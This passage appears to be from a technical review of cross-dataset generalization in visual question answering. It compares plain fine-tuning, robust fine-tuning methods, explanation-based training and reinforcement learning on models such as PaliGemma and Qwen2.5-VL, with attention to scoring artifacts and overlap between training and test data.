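Plain fine-tuning of PaliGemma on VQA v2 raised accuracy on all nine other datasets. Huang and colleagues contrast this with image classification, where fine-tuning often makes a model worse on unfamiliar images. They suggest that PaliGemma avoided this because fine-tuning kept the same training objective as pretraining. The original model was also a raw pretraining checkpoint that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so almost any training on question answering could help.

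SPD beat plain fine-tuning by an average of about one point on both the near and far sets. FTP lost 4.5 points on VQA v2 but gained 7 on TextVQA and about 3 on each of the other far sets. Limiting how far the weights moved from their pretrained values therefore preserved useful abilities, especially reading text.

The gains are small compared with the gaps that remain. After plain fine-tuning on VQA v2, PaliGemma scored about 50 points lower on VizWiz than its developers reported after training it on VizWiz, and FTP recovered less than 3 of those points. Forgetting can't explain most of that gap, since the model scored only 16.84 on VizWiz before fine-tuning.

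FTP's advantage also depends on the model. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on a tenth of VQA v2, FTP scored lower than plain fine-tuning on VQA v2 and on both groups of other datasets. SPD scored about 1 to 2 points higher on all three. But FTP raised PaliGemma's accuracy on VQA v2 from 64.97 to 66.40 when the training set was GQA.

Fine-tuning all of PaliGemma's weights on a tenth of VQA v2 gave 95.80 on VQA v2's validation questions, almost 10 points more than training small matrices on the full dataset. This result is hard to interpret because such a high score from much less data suggests that some validation questions may have been in the training data.

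VQA-CP is a poor test in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, because a model trained on VQA v2 has already trained on many of VQA-CP's test questions. The test set's answer frequencies are also unusual only compared with VQA-CP's own training set, which Huang and colleagues did not use. The fine-tuned model's score of 86.21, almost the same as on VQA v2, therefore doesn't show that it can handle changed answer frequencies.

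Huang and colleagues also looked for signs of shortcuts in the model's attention, the weights that control how much each word or image patch draws on the others. After plain fine-tuning, attention from the question's words to one another was 1.90 times their attention to the image on examples close to the training data, but only 1.42 times on distant ones. They suggest that the model relies on shortcuts in the text when a question resembles those it was trained on. However, the ratio for PaliGemma showed a similar decline before fine-tuning, from 2.37 to 1.93, so the pattern can't come only from training on VQA v2.

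They also report that with more robust methods, the joint distance depends less on the separate image and question distances. Their figures don't support this well, since the correlation between question distance and joint distance is 0.48 for plain fine-tuning but 0.51 for SPD and 0.58 for FTP, the two most robust methods.

### When fine-tuning makes a model worse elsewhere

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on models that could already answer questions well. In *StaR-KVQA*, Wen, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on OK-VQA or FVQA, two datasets of questions that require outside knowledge, and tested each version on both.

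One study compared ordinary fine-tuning on answers with its own method, in which the model first writes explanations for the training questions. For each question, the model outlines which facts connect the picture to the answer, then turns the outline into an explanation. It makes three or four attempts and picks the best one itself. The model is then fine-tuned on both the explanation and the correct answer.

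| Model | Tested on | Untouched | Ordinary, same dataset | Ordinary, other dataset | With explanations, same dataset | With explanations, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | FVQA | 71.61 | 73.91 | 64.77 | 82.82 | 82.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OK-VQA | 75.74 | 76.36 | 67.50 | 91.51 | 85.45 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | FVQA | 66.09 | 74.68 | 63.45 | 80.19 | 80.09 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | OK-VQA | 67.84 | 75.30 | 64.19 | 90.01 | 79.59 |
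| Gemma-3-12B | FVQA | 70.64 | 73.73 | 66.83 | 81.20 | 81.20 |
| Gemma-3-12B | OK-VQA | 71.40 | 74.45 | 63.91 | 91.90 | 83.43 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the other dataset lowered accuracy in all six cases, by 2.6 to 8.2 points. The untouched model's score makes it possible to split the cross-dataset gap into two parts:

gap = (trained on the test's dataset − untouched) + (untouched − trained on the other dataset).

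For Qwen on OK-VQA, this gives 8.9 = 0.6 + 8.2, after rounding, so almost the whole gap comes from the damage done by training on FVQA rather than the benefit of training on OK-VQA. For Llama on FVQA, the split is 11.2 = 8.6 + 2.6, so most of the gap comes from what the model gained by training on FVQA. Two gaps of the same size can therefore have different causes. Older studies could not separate these causes because their models could not answer questions before fine-tuning.

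Training with explanations nearly eliminated the gap on FVQA but left gaps of 6 to 10 points on OK-VQA. Wen and colleagues credit the structure of the explanations. Another possible reason is that the model wrote the explanations itself, so training on them changed its usual way of answering less than training on short human answers did.

The scoring may also favor longer responses. The study's examples include whole paragraphs from models that were not fine-tuned, which exact matching would mark wrong, so the scoring apparently gives credit for an answer contained in a longer response. The model trained with explanations sometimes lists several "possible answers", such as "atlantic, pacific" for a question about which sea a photograph shows. A model that gives one short answer has fewer chances to match the annotators. This may partly explain both the drop after ordinary fine-tuning and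 the explanation method's scores of 90 percent or more on OK-VQA. Agreement among the annotators on that dataset is 82.8 percent, according to Changpinyo and colleagues.

The question about the sea also shows that a correct answer may not match the annotators' answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the ship and the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr and answered "Persian Gulf", but the annotators' most common answer was "atlantic".

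### Reinforcement learning instead of fixed answers

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. A model trained this way might pick up fewer of a dataset's conventions because it isn't copying the wording of given answers.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer another explanation. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the strength of the learning signal for each answer is

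advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If six of eight answers to a question are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. So reinforcement learning skips the questions a model can't yet answer, while supervised fine-tuning trains on them.

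Lu and colleagues tested whether hard training examples make a model worse on new datasets by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image classification with supervised learning only. Training on hard photographs raised its accuracy on similar photographs from 78.26 to 85.34 percent but lowered accuracy on artistic renderings from 57.32 to 43.25 percent. Training on photographs of medium difficulty raised both, to 85.52 and 58.67 percent. They report that supervised fine-tuning without the hard examples carried over even better than reinforcement learning.

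The effect was much smaller when the task was to locate a described object in a picture, and Lu and colleagues did not test VQA in this experiment. The effect could well occur in VQA too, since the hard questions in a VQA dataset include those whose expected answer follows an unfamiliar convention. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also argues that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the training data are suitable.

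Comparisons on visual questions tend to favor reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning. In *Vero* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's average score across many visual tasks from 52.4 to 57.2, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised it only to 52.8. Supervised fine-tuning on another large collection, FineVision, lowered the average to 46.2. These averages don't measure the gap between two datasets.

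*Stop Thinking, Start Looking* (2026) comes closer to a cross-dataset design, training on financial documents and testing on two other document benchmarks. But reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning also raised the score on the financial documents, from 0.668 to 0.718 out of 1. A higher score on the other two benchmarks could therefore reflect a better model overall rather than better transfer.

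Reinforcement learning can also improve scores on datasets not used in training. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 84.2 to 87.4 on A-OKVQA and from 38.6 to 43.1 on SimpleVQA. The paper's new method, which concentrates learning on the words that depend most on the image, reached 87.9 and 43.8. Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the gain, although the paper attributes the new method's better transfer to visual grounding.

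*TTRV* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to unlabeled test examples and rewards answers that the model gives often. Training on pictures of food raised accuracy on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, by 2.52 percent. The paper takes this as evidence of better visual understanding, but such gains may have causes other than better answers.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, examined what this method changes when answers are free-form. Across three models and eight datasets, it turned 4,131 wrong answers into right ones under exact matching. In 72.3 percent of these cases, the original response already contained the correct answer, and training only changed its form, for example from "A car" to "Car". Average accuracy rose by 3.36 points, while the share of responses that contained a correct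 answer fell by 0.41 points. The TTRV experiments used multiple-choice questions, so this finding doesn't directly explain their results.

He and colleagues designed a different reward, which favors responses that depend on both the image and the question. They measure this dependence by how much less likely a response becomes when they blank out the image or hide the question. Their transfer results suggest that the form of the answer still matters a great deal. Training InternVL2.5-4B on 20 unlabeled questions about relations between objects in GQA raised its accuracy on COCO-QA's number questions from 36.0 to 75.3, about the same as the 74.7 it reached after training on the number questions themselves. Twenty questions about relations can hardly have taught the model to count, so it more likely learned to reply with a bare number.

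### Fewer datasets are unseen

The most direct way to close a cross-dataset gap is to train on both datasets, and developers of vision-language models now often do. LXMERT's pretraining data already included both VQA v2 and GQA, as did the training data for LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model from 2023.

Such training can noticeably affect scores. He and colleagues tested nine unmodified models, and LLaVA-1.5 scored lowest on three datasets that require reading text but highest on GQA's relation questions, with 41.54 compared with 33.69 for the much newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The most likely reason is its earlier exposure to GQA's questions and expected answers.

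If a model's original training data included dataset B, a transfer experiment that fine-tunes it on dataset A and tests it on B partly measures how much it has forgotten about B. Forgetting could explain the drops that Wen and colleagues found, if the three models had already been trained on OK-VQA or FVQA. Outsiders can't check this when developers don't publish the full list of training data.

Researchers deal with the overlap in several ways. LLaVA-1.5's developers marked the benchmarks whose training images the model had seen. Changpinyo and colleagues split OK-VQA differently from the other datasets to keep its test photographs out of training, and Lu and colleagues removed all COCO photographs from one of their tests of locating objects. These steps avoid testing a model on familiar photographs, but the style of question can still be familiar. Avoiding this would require starting from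 a model with a known training history, or writing new questions after its training has ended.
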